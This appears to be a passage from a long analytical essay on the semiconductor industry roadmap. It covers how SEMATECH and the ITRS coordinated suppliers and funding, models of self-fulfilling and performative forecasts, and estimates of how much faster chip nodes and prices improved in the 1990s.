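Chip wiring shows how a planning requirement could reach the factory. The 1994 organisers specified how many layers of wiring a chip would have in each generation. Each added layer leaves bumps in the insulation above it, which is a problem because a lithography machine can focus only on a nearly flat surface. At the SEMATECH workshops of 1987 and 1988, the group planning the 500-nanometre process had already concluded that manufacturers would have to flatten the insulation on any chip with more than two layers of metal.

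Spencer and Seidel say this conclusion led SEMATECH to concentrate on chemical-mechanical planarization, in which a machine polishes the wafer with a pad and an abrasive liquid. SEMATECH existed largely to pay suppliers to improve their equipment, so its decision gave toolmakers money and a reason to build better polishing machines. Under the national roadmap, the working group on wiring took over the requirement and revised it for each generation. A university chemist who wanted to study how the liquid removes material could apply to the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), which the SIA had set up in 1982 to fund academic research.

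The supplier also had a deadline. The ITRS says toolmakers typically finish the production version of a machine 12 to 24 months before chip production begins, and must build and test prototypes before that. For chips due in 1998, the production machine had to be ready in 1996 or 1997. The supplier therefore had to start spending well before it could know how many machines its customers would buy.

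Suppliers also had to know the wafer size early, because a machine built for one size cannot simply take a bigger one. The 1992 table listed 200 or 400 millimetres for 1998, which was too uncertain to be much help in designing a machine. The 1994 edition specified 300 millimetres for the generations from 180 to 130 nanometres. Two research consortia, one American-led and one Japanese, then organised the move to 300 millimetres. As part of it, suppliers replaced their own designs for carrying and loading wafers with one standard container that automated systems could move around the factory.

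### How money followed the roadmap

The roadmap contained no implementation plan. Irei points out that it made no person or organisation responsible for any milestone and gave no research budgets. The organisers also avoided naming a preferred solution so that they wouldn't bias the search. They did suggest how to divide the funding: companies would pay for their own work on the first two generations, everyone would contribute to research on the third and fourth, and universities, government laboratories and consortia would lead on the fifth.

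The schedule had force because organisations with money used it to decide what to fund. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan and arranged its programmes under the same technical headings. *SEMATECH and the national technology roadmap* (Brown, 1995) describes keeping its activities aligned with the roadmap as one of the consortium's key goals. The roadmap could change SEMATECH's plans quickly. The 1992 groups concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and in 1993 SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in those areas.

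The SRC pooled money from about 30 member companies for university research and relied mainly on the roadmap to decide how to spend it. Academics who wanted a grant therefore had good reason to show which of the needs listed in the roadmap their work would meet. Federal agencies also used the roadmap to help set their chip research priorities.

Equipment and materials companies treated the industry roadmap as a guideline for their own research, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022). Specialists also wrote more detailed roadmaps based on it. *The Sematech failure analysis roadmap*, for instance, uses the 1994 edition to identify what engineers who investigate faulty chips would need through 2007.

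Coordinating all this cost very little. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the roadmap at about $1 million a year, while SEMATECH's annual budget was $200 million. The figure probably leaves out most of the time that participants' employers donated. If 300 people each gave ten working days, at $500 a day, their time alone would be worth $1.5 million. Even several million dollars would have been small compared with spending on the research that the roadmap helped to direct.

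The ITRS says that taking part did not commit any company to its targets, and that nobody should use them as the basis for legal claims. It describes the roadmap mainly as a guide to where research should focus if the industry was to stay on Moore's law. It also accepts that the roadmap was "to a certain extent" a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies measured themselves against one another by its targets. Although the targets were not binding, a toolmaker that had spent three years designing a machine for one of them could not recover the money it had spent.

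### Why rivals could plan together

Competing firms that meet to discuss when new technology should arrive run a legal risk, because they could be agreeing not to outdo one another as well as planning to share the cost of research. Flamm observes that antitrust authorities would normally be sceptical of such close coordination. US law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning a court need not ask whether they did harm. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can ordinarily recover three times their losses.

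The U.S. Congress reduced this risk for joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of October 1984. The Act requires courts to judge a research venture under the "rule of reason", by weighing its actual effects on competition. It can also limit a successful plaintiff to actual damages, plus interest and legal costs. To qualify for this limit, the partners must notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, stating who they are and what they intend to do (OpenJurist, *15 USC 4305*).

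SEMATECH needed this protection because its founders were direct competitors that together held most of the country's chipmaking capacity, and a lawsuit for triple damages could have been ruinous. Flamm thinks the law sheltered the roadmap too, which is plausible because SEMATECH helped to run it. But the limit on damages covered only conduct described in a venture's notification, so it did not automatically extend to every company that sent someone to Irving or Boulder. The law also did not legalise collusion, so a secret agreement to delay a new generation of chips could still have been challenged in court. Publishing the roadmap, leaving out individual companies' products and requiring no commitments probably helped to protect the participants from antitrust lawsuits.

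### The organisers' own doubts

Spencer and Seidel wanted other sciences to adopt roadmaps, but they acknowledged the drawbacks. A roadmap is out of date as soon as it is finished and is "by definition, incorrect". Making one is expensive and takes many people several months. Basic researchers think their results are too unpredictable to schedule, and most universities believe that individual researchers and their graduate students are best at choosing academic topics.

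Frequent revision deals with the first problem fairly well. The scientists' objection is harder to answer, because the method depended on knowing what the next generation would require. Engineers could calculate a memory cell's size 12 years ahead because they had a rule for shrinking it. Mathematicians and biologists usually have no such rule, so a committee setting dates for discoveries in those fields would mostly be guessing.

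## When can publishing a forecast help to make it true?

A roadmap's targets can come true because they were based on a good understanding of chips, or because hundreds of firms then worked to meet its dates. A good record of accuracy is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other, as some simple algebra shows.

### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast f of how many times the number of components on a chip will double over the next ten years. The industry reacts, and the actual number of doublings turns out to be

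y = a + b × f

Here b is the feedback strength, or how far the outcome moves when the published forecast moves by one unit, and a covers everything else that affects the outcome. If b is zero, publishing the forecast doesn't change the outcome. If b is 0.9, raising the forecast by one doubling raises the outcome by 0.9 of a doubling.

The forecast is right when y = f. Then f = a + bf, which gives the fixed point f* = a/(1 − b), the forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. For any other forecast, the error is f − y = (1 − b)f − a = (1 − b)(f − f*).

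Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, so the industry achieves 0.5 doublings per decade plus 0.9 times the number forecast. The fixed point, where the forecast comes exactly true, is 0.5/0.1 = 5 doublings, which is Moore's 1975 pace. If an analyst publishes a forecast of seven, the industry speeds up and achieves 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8, so the forecast misses by only 0.2. A forecast of three leads to 3.2 and also misses by 0.2. Either analyst would look like an excellent forecaster, although the number of components grows by a factor of about 111 in the first case and nine in the second. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of insight when feedback is strong.

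The next table keeps the fixed point at five doublings and varies the feedback.

| Feedback strength | Outcome if the analyst publishes 7 | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 0.2 |

If b is negative, the forecast is self-defeating. An example is the three-year cycle, which Moore said firms tried to beat once they knew about it. If b is 1, every forecast comes true when a is zero, and none does when a is not zero.

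*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) applies almost the same equation to probabilities. The true chance of an event becomes a weighted average of the chance an expert announces and the chance it would have had without the announcement. In this version the fixed point is the original chance, so a public forecast is perfectly accurate only if it changes nothing. The paper also models voters who stay home when their candidate looks certain to win. By its formula, if a candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning and a pollster announces 90 percent, the chance drops to about 64 percent.

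Regular revision may not expose a bad forecast. Suppose b is 0.9 and each new edition repeats the last outcome. The analyst who started at 7 publishes 6.8 next, then 6.62, and after ten revisions is still 0.7 doublings above the fixed point, yet no forecast has missed by more than 0.2. Publishing two different forecasts under identical conditions would reveal the feedback. If forecasts of 7 and 3 led to outcomes of 6.8 and 3.2, then b would be the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in forecasts, 3.6/4, or 0.9. The chip industry had only one history, so nobody could make that comparison directly.

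### When a correct public forecast exists

*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, who wrote about election polls in the same year, showed that his claim was too strong.

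Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. Suppose the price of wheat at harvest is 12 minus half the price growers expected at planting, because growers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price. If they expect last year's price of 10, the harvest price will be 7, and a forecaster can correctly predict 7 if she keeps her prediction private. If she publishes it and the growers believe her, they will plant less and the price will be 8.5. The correct public forecast is 8, because growers who expect 8 will plant just enough to make the price 8.

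The general result requires that the outcome stay within fixed limits and respond to the forecast without jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, from 0 to 100 percent, the resulting outcome runs up the side, and the diagonal marks where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0 the outcome cannot lie below the diagonal, and at 100 it cannot lie above it. An unbroken line within the square that joins the outcomes at these two forecasts must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

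Decisions in industry often do change abruptly, because a firm either builds a factory or doesn't. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which started the field the survey covers, gives an extreme case in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is one half or more, and 1 if it is lower. Every forecast is wrong, and a forecaster who always publishes the last outcome as the next forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

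A correct forecast can fail to exist only if a higher forecast sometimes lowers the outcome. If it never does, a graph of outcome against forecast can only jump upwards. The diagonal marks where the two are equal, and an upward jump cannot carry the line from above it to below it, so at least one correct forecast exists. Self-fulfilling forecasts are more likely to have the problem that several forecasts would each come true if published.

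Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If half of the wheat growers ignore the forecast and keep expecting 10, the correct public forecast falls from 8 to 7.6. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

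In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can learn to make predictions that match outcomes on average, even if people's responses to them change abruptly. The proof requires that the forecaster be allowed to choose predictions partly at random.

His own example shows that a forecast can be accurate in this sense and still be of little use. In the example, an event's true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast, so no single forecast is right. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 percent and slightly more can be right on average to within any margin, however small. But the event then happens about half the time, and the forecast doesn't help anyone guess on which occasions. If the forecaster had announced 0 or 100 percent, the true chance would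 have been 1 or 99 percent, and anyone could have predicted the event almost perfectly.

### The most accurate forecast can be an exaggeration

Machine-learning researchers found the same problem in models that make predictions about people. If a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data that the previous model influenced. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative prediction and distinguish two properties that a good prediction might have.

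A prediction is stable if the data that appear after its publication give the forecaster no reason to change it. It is optimal if it has the smallest average error of all the predictions the forecaster could have published, when each is compared with the outcomes it would have caused. In the equation for chips, the fixed point is both stable and optimal because its error is zero, but when chance also affects the outcome, a prediction can be one without being the other.

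Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In a version with illustrative numbers, the coin's chance of landing heads is 60 percent plus a fifth of the chance the forecaster announces. The stable forecast is 75 percent, since 60 plus a fifth of 75 is 75. Its average squared error, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is 0.1875. If the forecaster instead announces 83 percent, the true chance rises to 76.6 percent, so the forecast is 6.4 points too high. Yet the average squared error falls slightly, to 0.183, because a coin that lands heads more often is easier to predict.

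Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe these as two ways of being good at prediction: learning how the world is, and steering it somewhere more predictable. For this coin, the stable prediction is close to the best one, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart. Because forecasters can steer outcomes, anybody who pays them for accuracy may be rewarding exaggeration. "Best" here also refers only to the forecaster's error. For example, a bank would predict defaults very accurately if its high interest rates ruined nearly every borrower it expected to default.

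A forecaster at a stable point is unlikely to notice that another forecast would have done better, because the only outcomes they can check are those that followed the current forecast, and these match it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber.

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated revision settles at a stable point. Outcomes must not respond too strongly to changes in the prediction, and the way the forecaster measures error must meet some conditions. In the simple equation, b has to lie between −1 and 1. With b at −1.5, a forecast that starts two units above the fixed point moves to three units below it, then 4.5 above, and so on. Smaller revisions can prevent these growing swings. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards the last outcome each time, the distance from the fixed point shrinks to a quarter of its previous size at every revision. *When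 Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that slow down the retraining of models to prevent such large jumps.

### Two firms that need each other

The equation assumes that firms react to a forecast but doesn't explain why. One good reason is that some investments are complementary, meaning they pay off only if other firms make theirs in time.

Suppose a chipmaker and a toolmaker must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to have its part of the next chip generation ready in two years or three. If both aim for two years, each earns 5. If both aim for three, each earns 3. If they choose differently, the slower firm earns 2 and the faster one earns nothing, because a faster chipmaker would have no machines for its new process and a faster toolmaker would have no buyer for its new machines.

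| One firm's profit | Partner goes fast | Partner goes slow |
|---|---|---|
| It goes fast | 5 | 0 |
| It goes slow | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a firm believes its partner will go fast with probability p. Going fast then earns 5p on average, and going slow earns 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p. Going fast is at least as good when 5p ≥ 3 − p, which means p is at least 50 percent. If both firms set p at 40 percent, going fast earns 2.0 and going slow earns 2.6, so both go slow. At 60 percent, going fast earns 3.0 and going slow earns 2.4, so both go fast. If a published forecast moves both firms from 40 to 60 percent, each firm's profit therefore rises from 3 to 5, even though the forecast doesn't make the machines easier to build.

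Beliefs could move that far even if the firms have little confidence in the forecast. Suppose the chipmaker thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the toolmaker will follow the published schedule, and otherwise still gives the toolmaker a 40 percent chance of going fast. The overall chance that the toolmaker goes fast is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4, or 60 percent. This works only if the schedule is public. If a consultant had privately told each firm that two years was feasible, the chipmaker would not know what the toolmaker had heard.

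Real factories need many suppliers, which makes coordination harder. Suppose a chipmaker needs ten suppliers to be ready, one failure does as much harm as ten, and each supplier's chance of being ready is independent of the others'. The chipmaker then needs to be about 93 percent sure of each supplier to be 50 percent sure that all ten will be ready. Ordinary optimism about partners doesn't reach that level, so a schedule they had all helped to write could be very useful.

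Publishing a pessimistic forecast can also help to make it true in the same game. A respected roadmap that forecasts three years may lower the firms' belief from 60 percent to 40 percent, and both then go slow. The forecast proves accurate, and each firm earns 3 instead of 5. Neither firm can do better by changing course alone, because a firm that goes fast while the other goes slow earns nothing. MacKenzie's supercomputer designers, who aimed no higher than the rate they all expected, may have been in roughly this position.

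Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and those who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic on it. He finds that when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even if the same prediction would have been wrong had it been kept private. The forecaster's main obstacle is then credibility. The chipmaker and the toolmaker are trackers, so this result fits them well.

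### A race needs no forecast

In another example, a second chipmaker that sells to the same customers takes the toolmaker's place. If both chipmakers go slow, each earns 3. If both go fast, each earns only 2, because they spend more and divide the same market. If only one goes fast, it earns 4 and the slower one earns 1.

| One firm's profit | Rival goes fast | Rival goes slow |
|---|---|---|
| It goes fast | 2 | 4 |
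| It goes slow | 1 | 3 |

A firm earns exactly 1 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. A forecast can therefore raise the firm's estimate of the chance that its rival will go fast from 0 to 100 percent without changing its decision. Both firms go fast, and both earn less than if they had both gone slow. They could avoid this only through an enforceable agreement, which might well be illegal between competitors.

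An outsider could easily mistake a race for coordination, because in both cases the firms keep to the fast schedule and may credit Moore's law for it. The two should look different when one party is late. A chipmaker has reason to delay its own spending if it learns that its toolmaker will miss the date, but it has just as much reason to hurry as before if the late party is a rival.

Flamm describes something close to a race among chipmakers after they had moved to a two-year cycle. Despite repeated calls to slow down so that firms could earn more on each generation, none did, because a firm that slowed down would probably lose out to rivals that kept going. This is hard to reconcile with the view that chipmakers kept up the pace only because it was in the roadmap.

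But a chipmaker needs machines to race, so both games probably describe parts of the same industry. Competition among chipmakers could even partly replace the roadmap, because a toolmaker that sees several customers racing can be fairly sure that at least one will buy early, even without a published schedule. The roadmap would then matter mainly for details that competition does not settle, such as the wafer size, and for suppliers who could not see the race clearly.

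### Too much weight on what everyone can see

Coordination also has a drawback when the people involved know things that the forecast leaves out. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who want their actions to fit the true state of the world but also to match what others do. Each person has some private information and sees one public signal. Because the public signal is evidence about the world and also a guide to what everyone else is thinking, people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

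In Morris and Shin's model, if people care three times as much about matching others as about being right, and a public signal is as reliable as their private information, they give the public signal 80 percent of the weight. Someone who only wanted the truth would give it half. If a roadmap forecasts two years and a firm's own equally good engineering data point to three, the best estimate is 2.5 years, but the firm plans for 2.2. Every other firm gives the roadmap the same extra weight, so an error in it affects all their plans.

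Whether publication does harm overall depends on the quality of the public signal. The figures below come from the same case, in which the private clue has a precision of 1. Precision is one divided by the variance of a source's errors.

| Precision of the public signal | Average squared error of people's actions |
|---|---|
| No public signal | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |

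Here, a public signal is worse than none unless it is at least half as precise as private knowledge. Morris and Shin find that better public information always helps when people have no useful private information.

Svensson's (2005) reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that the model actually favours openness. His case is strong for slight improvements in the precision of an existing public signal, which can do harm only if the signal is less than one eighth as precise as the private clues, however much people care about matching. Few official forecasts are that imprecise compared with what individuals know. His case is weaker for a forecaster deciding whether to publish at all, because a signal can be worse than silence over a wider range of precision, as the table shows.

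The model also leaves out the main benefit of coordination in chips. Its measure of welfare counts only how close people's actions come to the truth, so matching others has no value for the group. But a chipmaker and a toolmaker produce more when they are ready at the same time. For them, a mediocre shared date could easily be better than two good private guesses that disagree. Following the consensus is more dangerous when choosing a technology than when choosing a date, because a few firms that try something else give the industry a second chance if the consensus is wrong.

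### False rankings in a music market

Direct evidence on false forecasts is scarce because few people would let an experimenter mislead a whole industry. Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts instead misled people about the popularity of songs. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), 12,207 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The site showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. After real counts had built up, the experimenters reversed the ranking for some later visitors, so that the most popular song appeared with the count of the least popular, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

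For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inverted ranking did not last across the whole market, partly because the best songs rose back up the ranking. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

*Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006) reports an earlier experiment of the same kind, with 14,341 participants and no false rankings. Some participants saw how many times others had downloaded each song, and some did not. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that those who did were divided among eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts. The researchers could therefore compare eight histories of the same songs, a comparison that isn't possible for chips. Stronger social influence made success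 more unequal and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did badly.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the music-market data, treating sampling a song and downloading it as separate steps. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. If technology works the same way, a forecast can lead people to test an approach but cannot make them adopt one that fails the test.

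False signals may also have a stronger effect in one direction than the other. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports an experiment in which Lev Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned a first vote to more than 100,000 comments on a website. Comments that started with a false positive vote went on to receive more positive votes. Those that started with a false negative vote attracted extra votes of both kinds, which roughly cancelled out. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that a better option can recover when some people choose it despite the crowd, which gives the next people a reason to do the same.

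Chip firms with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake should be harder to fool than people choosing songs to download, which costs almost nothing. But a song is finished before anyone ranks it, while a manufacturing process improves as firms spend money on it. An undeserved lead in funding could therefore turn into a real technical lead.

### What a technology forecast needs

A forecast can help bring about a technology only if somebody has a choice that the forecast could change. The effect should be largest where firms are close to deciding either way, as when they start at 40 percent in the coordination game. There, the chipmaker needs to believe that the toolmaker has at least a 17 percent chance of simply following the schedule. If they start at 10 percent, that minimum rises to 44 percent.

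The forecast also has to be specific. "Chips will keep improving" gives a toolmaker no line width to design for and no year to finish by. The forecast must be published before the partner with the longest lead time has to commit its money, which for makers of chip machines is several years before production. Firms also need some reason to think that their partners take the forecast seriously, such as having seen them help write it.

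None of this helps if nobody can make the predicted technology at a bearable cost. Suppose going fast pays 5 only if the new process works, and otherwise nothing. Then a firm that is certain its partner will go fast still prefers to go slow unless it thinks the process has at least a 40 percent chance of working. If it is only 60 percent sure of its partner, it needs that chance to be at least 80 percent. A persuasive forecast might raise these estimates too, but the firms may then spend the money on a process that doesn't work.

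Physical limits also change what an ambitious forecast can achieve. In the earlier example, the industry's fixed point is five doublings in ten years and its feedback strength is 0.9. If no amount of effort can produce more than six doublings, a forecast of seven yields six and misses by one. A forecast of six would have yielded 5.9, so the exaggeration gained only a tenth of a doubling. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention models in which wrong predictions reduce trust in a forecaster and so change how people respond. If the miss cut the feedback strength to 0.5, a forecast of six for the following decade would yield 5.5 doublings instead of 5.9, a loss four times as large as the gain from exaggerating.

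## How much faster did chips improve because of the roadmap?

The 1990s come closest to a test of the roadmap's effect, because the pace of chip manufacturing changed soon after the roadmap began. New technology nodes had been arriving about every three years, but from the mid-1990s until 2014 they arrived about every two. If the roadmap caused the change, it saved the industry about a year on every node. But a lot else was happening in those years, and the roadmap didn't forecast the speed-up.

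### The 1994 edition missed the speed-up

In 1992, under William Spencer, SEMATECH adopted a strategy that, according to Flamm, aimed to cut the time between nodes from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still kept the three-year interval. The 250-nanometre node then arrived a year early, in 1997, and the 1997 roadmap scheduled the 180-nanometre node for two years later.

The published forecast therefore came after the change. It may have helped firms keep up the new pace after 1997, but it can't have started that pace by forecasting two-year nodes, because before then it forecast three-year nodes. If the roadmap did help before 1997, it must have been in some other way, such as by helping SEMATECH identify which missing tools to fund. Firms may also have treated the three-year date as a target to beat, which is roughly how Moore remembered it.

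Even the date of the change is uncertain. According to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), the roadmaps first dated it to 1995, but editions after 2004 moved it to 1998. Flamm finds the case for the mid-1990s persuasive. The date matters because chip prices began to fall faster around 1995, which a change in 1998 could not have caused.

### What a faster node is worth

If each node halves a transistor's area and the cost of processing silicon stays constant, as in the earlier calculation, the gain from faster nodes is easy to work out.

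| | A node every three years | A node every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Density after six years | 4 times | 8 times |
| Density after twelve years | 16 times | 64 times |
| Yearly fall in cost per transistor | 21% | 29% |

Real chips also improved through better design. Flamm calculates that a new DRAM with four times the memory was typically only 1.4 times as large as the last one, rather than twice as large, as it would have been with finer lines alone. With that extra saving, the cost per component falls by 30 percent a year on three-year nodes and 41 percent on two-year nodes. The 41 percent figure is right only if designers also sped up, saving as much space in two years as they previously had in three. At their old pace, the cost would have fallen by about 37 percent a year.

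Intel's own figures suggest that the faster pace of new nodes reduced costs by less than this. In 2015 Intel published an index of its manufacturing costs, which Flamm reproduces. Between the 130-nanometre node of 2002 and the 22-nanometre node of 2012, the area per transistor shrank by about 38 percent per node instead of 50, partly because the wiring became more complex. The cost of processing a given area of silicon also rose by 5 to 8 percent a year. As a result, cost per transistor fell by about 16 percent a year. If the same five nodes had taken fifteen years instead of ten, it would have fallen by about 11 percent a year, so the faster pace added about five percentage points to the annual decline, not eight. Flamm is a little suspicious of the area figures, which decline so evenly that they look more like a trend line than measurements.

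### Prices fell faster for almost everything

Prices fell much faster in the late 1990s than any of these calculations would predict. Economists adjust chip prices for quality, so that a processor that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast counts as cheaper. Flamm gives these yearly changes in quality-adjusted prices:

| Product | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
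| DRAM | −8% | −53% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% |
| Diodes and other single components | +4% | −9% |
| Older (bipolar) digital chips | +5% | −4% |

The last three rows are a useful check. A diode lets current through in one direction, and a power transistor switches large currents. Neither gains much from finer lines, so two-year nodes should have made little difference to their prices. Yet prices of both also started to fall faster after 1995. Diodes became about 13 percent cheaper each year than they would have at their earlier rate, and power transistors about 10 percent cheaper. The gap was 36 percent for microprocessors and 50 percent for DRAMs.

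If whatever affected diodes and power transistors affected all chips equally, it would account for a fifth to a third of the acceleration in the fall of microprocessor prices, and 15 to 20 percent of the acceleration for DRAM. (These shares use logarithms, so that yearly percentage changes can be added.) Flamm takes the broad fall in prices as a sign that the speed-up in manufacturing affected the whole industry. Some of that speed-up may have reached simpler products, since factories move older products to newer equipment over time. But weaker demand or stronger competition would also be expected to lower prices generally, so such a fall is poor evidence of the roadmap's effect.

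The DRAM figures also exaggerate the change because they start from an unusually slow period. Prices fell 8 percent a year in the early 1990s, compared with an average of about 30 percent a year from 1974 to 1995. Demand for personal computers had surged, memory was scarce, and manufacturers could charge high prices. They then built more factories, and the resulting glut made prices collapse. Measured against the long-run average, the acceleration after 1995 is about 40 percent smaller than the table suggests, and the glut explains part of the rest.

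Profit margins matter for microprocessors too, because Intel dominated that market and could cut prices a long way without any change in its costs. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast*, used detailed data on Intel's operations and found that its markups on microprocessors shrank substantially. A smaller profit on each chip lowers the price index just as a lower production cost would.

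Flamm had reached a similar view by 2004. Even with two-year nodes and continued ingenuity in design, he could explain price declines of only a little over 40 percent a year, while DRAM and microprocessor prices were falling by more than 60 percent a year at their fastest. He attributed the rest to temporary causes, including swings in demand, tougher competition and shorter product lives, and predicted that the decline in prices would slow.

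### How much of the fall came from faster nodes

Flamm later estimated that roughly half of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s came from cheaper manufacturing of a given design, and the rest from everything else, including better designs and any change in margins. He attributed one-sixth to one-third of the manufacturing half to the move from a new node every three years to one every two years. By these estimates, faster nodes account for roughly 8 to 17 percent of the whole price fall.

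The upper figure is one-third because the industry introduced three nodes in six years instead of two. A third of the gains from new nodes therefore came from the faster pace, and the rest would have come anyway.

If new nodes had kept arriving every three years, microprocessor prices would, by these estimates, have fallen by about 55 to 59 percent a year instead of 62 percent. That difference compounds over time, so computing performance that cost $1,000 in 1995 and about $21 in 1999 would have cost between $29 and $40 in 1999 at the slower pace.

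Flamm rightly thinks his method understates the benefit, because smaller transistors are also faster and use less power, and cheap transistors encourage engineers to try new designs. In the extreme case where every improvement in microprocessors depended on new nodes, the faster pace would account for a third of the total improvement, and without it prices would have fallen by about 47 percent a year. The true share must be lower, since some of the price fall came from Intel's shrinking margins.

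Measuring how quickly processors run a standard set of programs also avoids the problem of margins, because it ignores prices. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, finds that the performance of Intel's processors grew by 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent from 1990 to 2000 and 23 percent from 2001 to 2008. In Pillai's model, growth depends on how often equipment makers offer better machines and on how well Intel's designers turn extra transistors into speed.

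Pillai gives equipment makers most of the credit for the acceleration. The average time between Intel's adoptions of new equipment fell from 4.35 years to about two, which in the model means that equipment makers innovated 2.13 times as fast as before. Intel's designs raised growth by a further factor of 1.24. But multiplying the two factors gives 2.6, and growth rose by a factor of only 1.8.

The likely reason is that Intel was catching up. Flamm explains that Intel fell behind in manufacturing after it left the DRAM business in 1985. It was two years behind the DRAM makers in 1989, three in 1991 and one in 1995, and was level with them in 1997. Intel's adoption dates therefore exaggerate how much faster new equipment was arriving. For the industry as a whole, the interval fell from three years to two, a factor of 1.5. Using that figure in Pillai's calculation gives 1.5 × 1.24, or about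 1.9, which is close to the actual increase.

The slowdown after 2000 also suggests that the node interval does not fully explain the boom of the 1990s. Manufacturers kept introducing a new node every two years, but growth in processor performance fell by more than half. Around 2003 and 2004, smaller transistors packed closely together began to produce more heat than ordinary cooling could remove, so designers could no longer raise the clock rate (how many steps a processor takes each second). They put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only if programmers can divide up the work.

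### Who sped up first

These are all estimates of the effect of faster nodes, whatever caused them. The roadmap's effect can't be larger than that unless it also improved chips in other ways, and it could be much smaller.

The case that the roadmap sped up chip improvement rests largely on timing and on the need for many suppliers to be ready at once. SEMATECH set out to shorten the time between chip generations, the industry began to plan its research jointly, and within a few years that time had shortened. Flamm, who has studied this for longer than almost anyone, still judged in 2021 that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in quickening the pace for more than a decade.

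But Intel's move to two-year nodes began around 1989, three years before the first national roadmap. Intel was trying to catch up with its rivals, so it had a reason to hurry without a shared schedule. After catching up, it kept the same pace, and other firms may simply have had to match it. Flamm himself also points to pressure from Korean firms, which had become major producers, and Taiwanese firms, which were growing fast. Deploying new technology sooner was a logical response to them.

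Pillai argues against two of the alternative explanations. One is competition from AMD, Intel's main rival in microprocessors, which drew close to Intel in the late 1990s and fell back after 2000. Pillai cites research suggesting that Intel innovates less when AMD competes with it, in which case Intel should have improved more slowly in the 1990s, not faster. The argument depends on that research, and it doesn't address competition among memory makers.

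The other is the boom in demand from the internet. In Pillai's model, higher demand could lead Intel to buy new equipment more often, but each purchase would then bring a smaller improvement. In fact, each new generation of equipment still shrank transistors to roughly 0.7 of their previous length. This doesn't rule out demand as an explanation, because the model assumes that equipment makers innovate at a fixed rate whatever the demand. Booming sales could have let them hire more engineers and innovate faster.

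Pillai reports that one industry analyst credited SEMATECH's coordination for the equipment makers' faster progress, but leaves the question to further research. Flamm notes that even if the roadmap did speed up progress, it may have done so either because the planning worked or because suppliers believed the specific targets that a large group of chipmakers had announced. He thinks it may be impossible to tell which. Only the second would be a self-fulfilling forecast in the strict sense, since the planning is closer to ordinary project management and would have helped even if nobody outside the working groups had seen the dates.

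### Why forecasts of slowing failed

The roadmap forecast a slowdown several times, but for years it didn't come. If published dates controlled the pace, these forecasts should have slowed the industry. The 1999 edition called for a longer gap between nodes, but chipmakers introduced the 130-nanometre node in 2001, only two years after the 180-nanometre one. The 2000 edition expected the three-year gap to return after 2005. Later editions kept the two-year cycle for the near future and again moved the slowdown to a later date.

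Chipmakers had little reason to follow a forecast of slower progress, because they were in the race described earlier. Firms have more reason to follow a forecast of faster progress, because a chipmaker that ignores it risks being late and a supplier that ignores it risks missing the first orders. They can take such a forecast as a warning about what others may do, and they lose less by preparing for a fast rival who turns out to be slow than by being unprepared for one who turns out to be fast.

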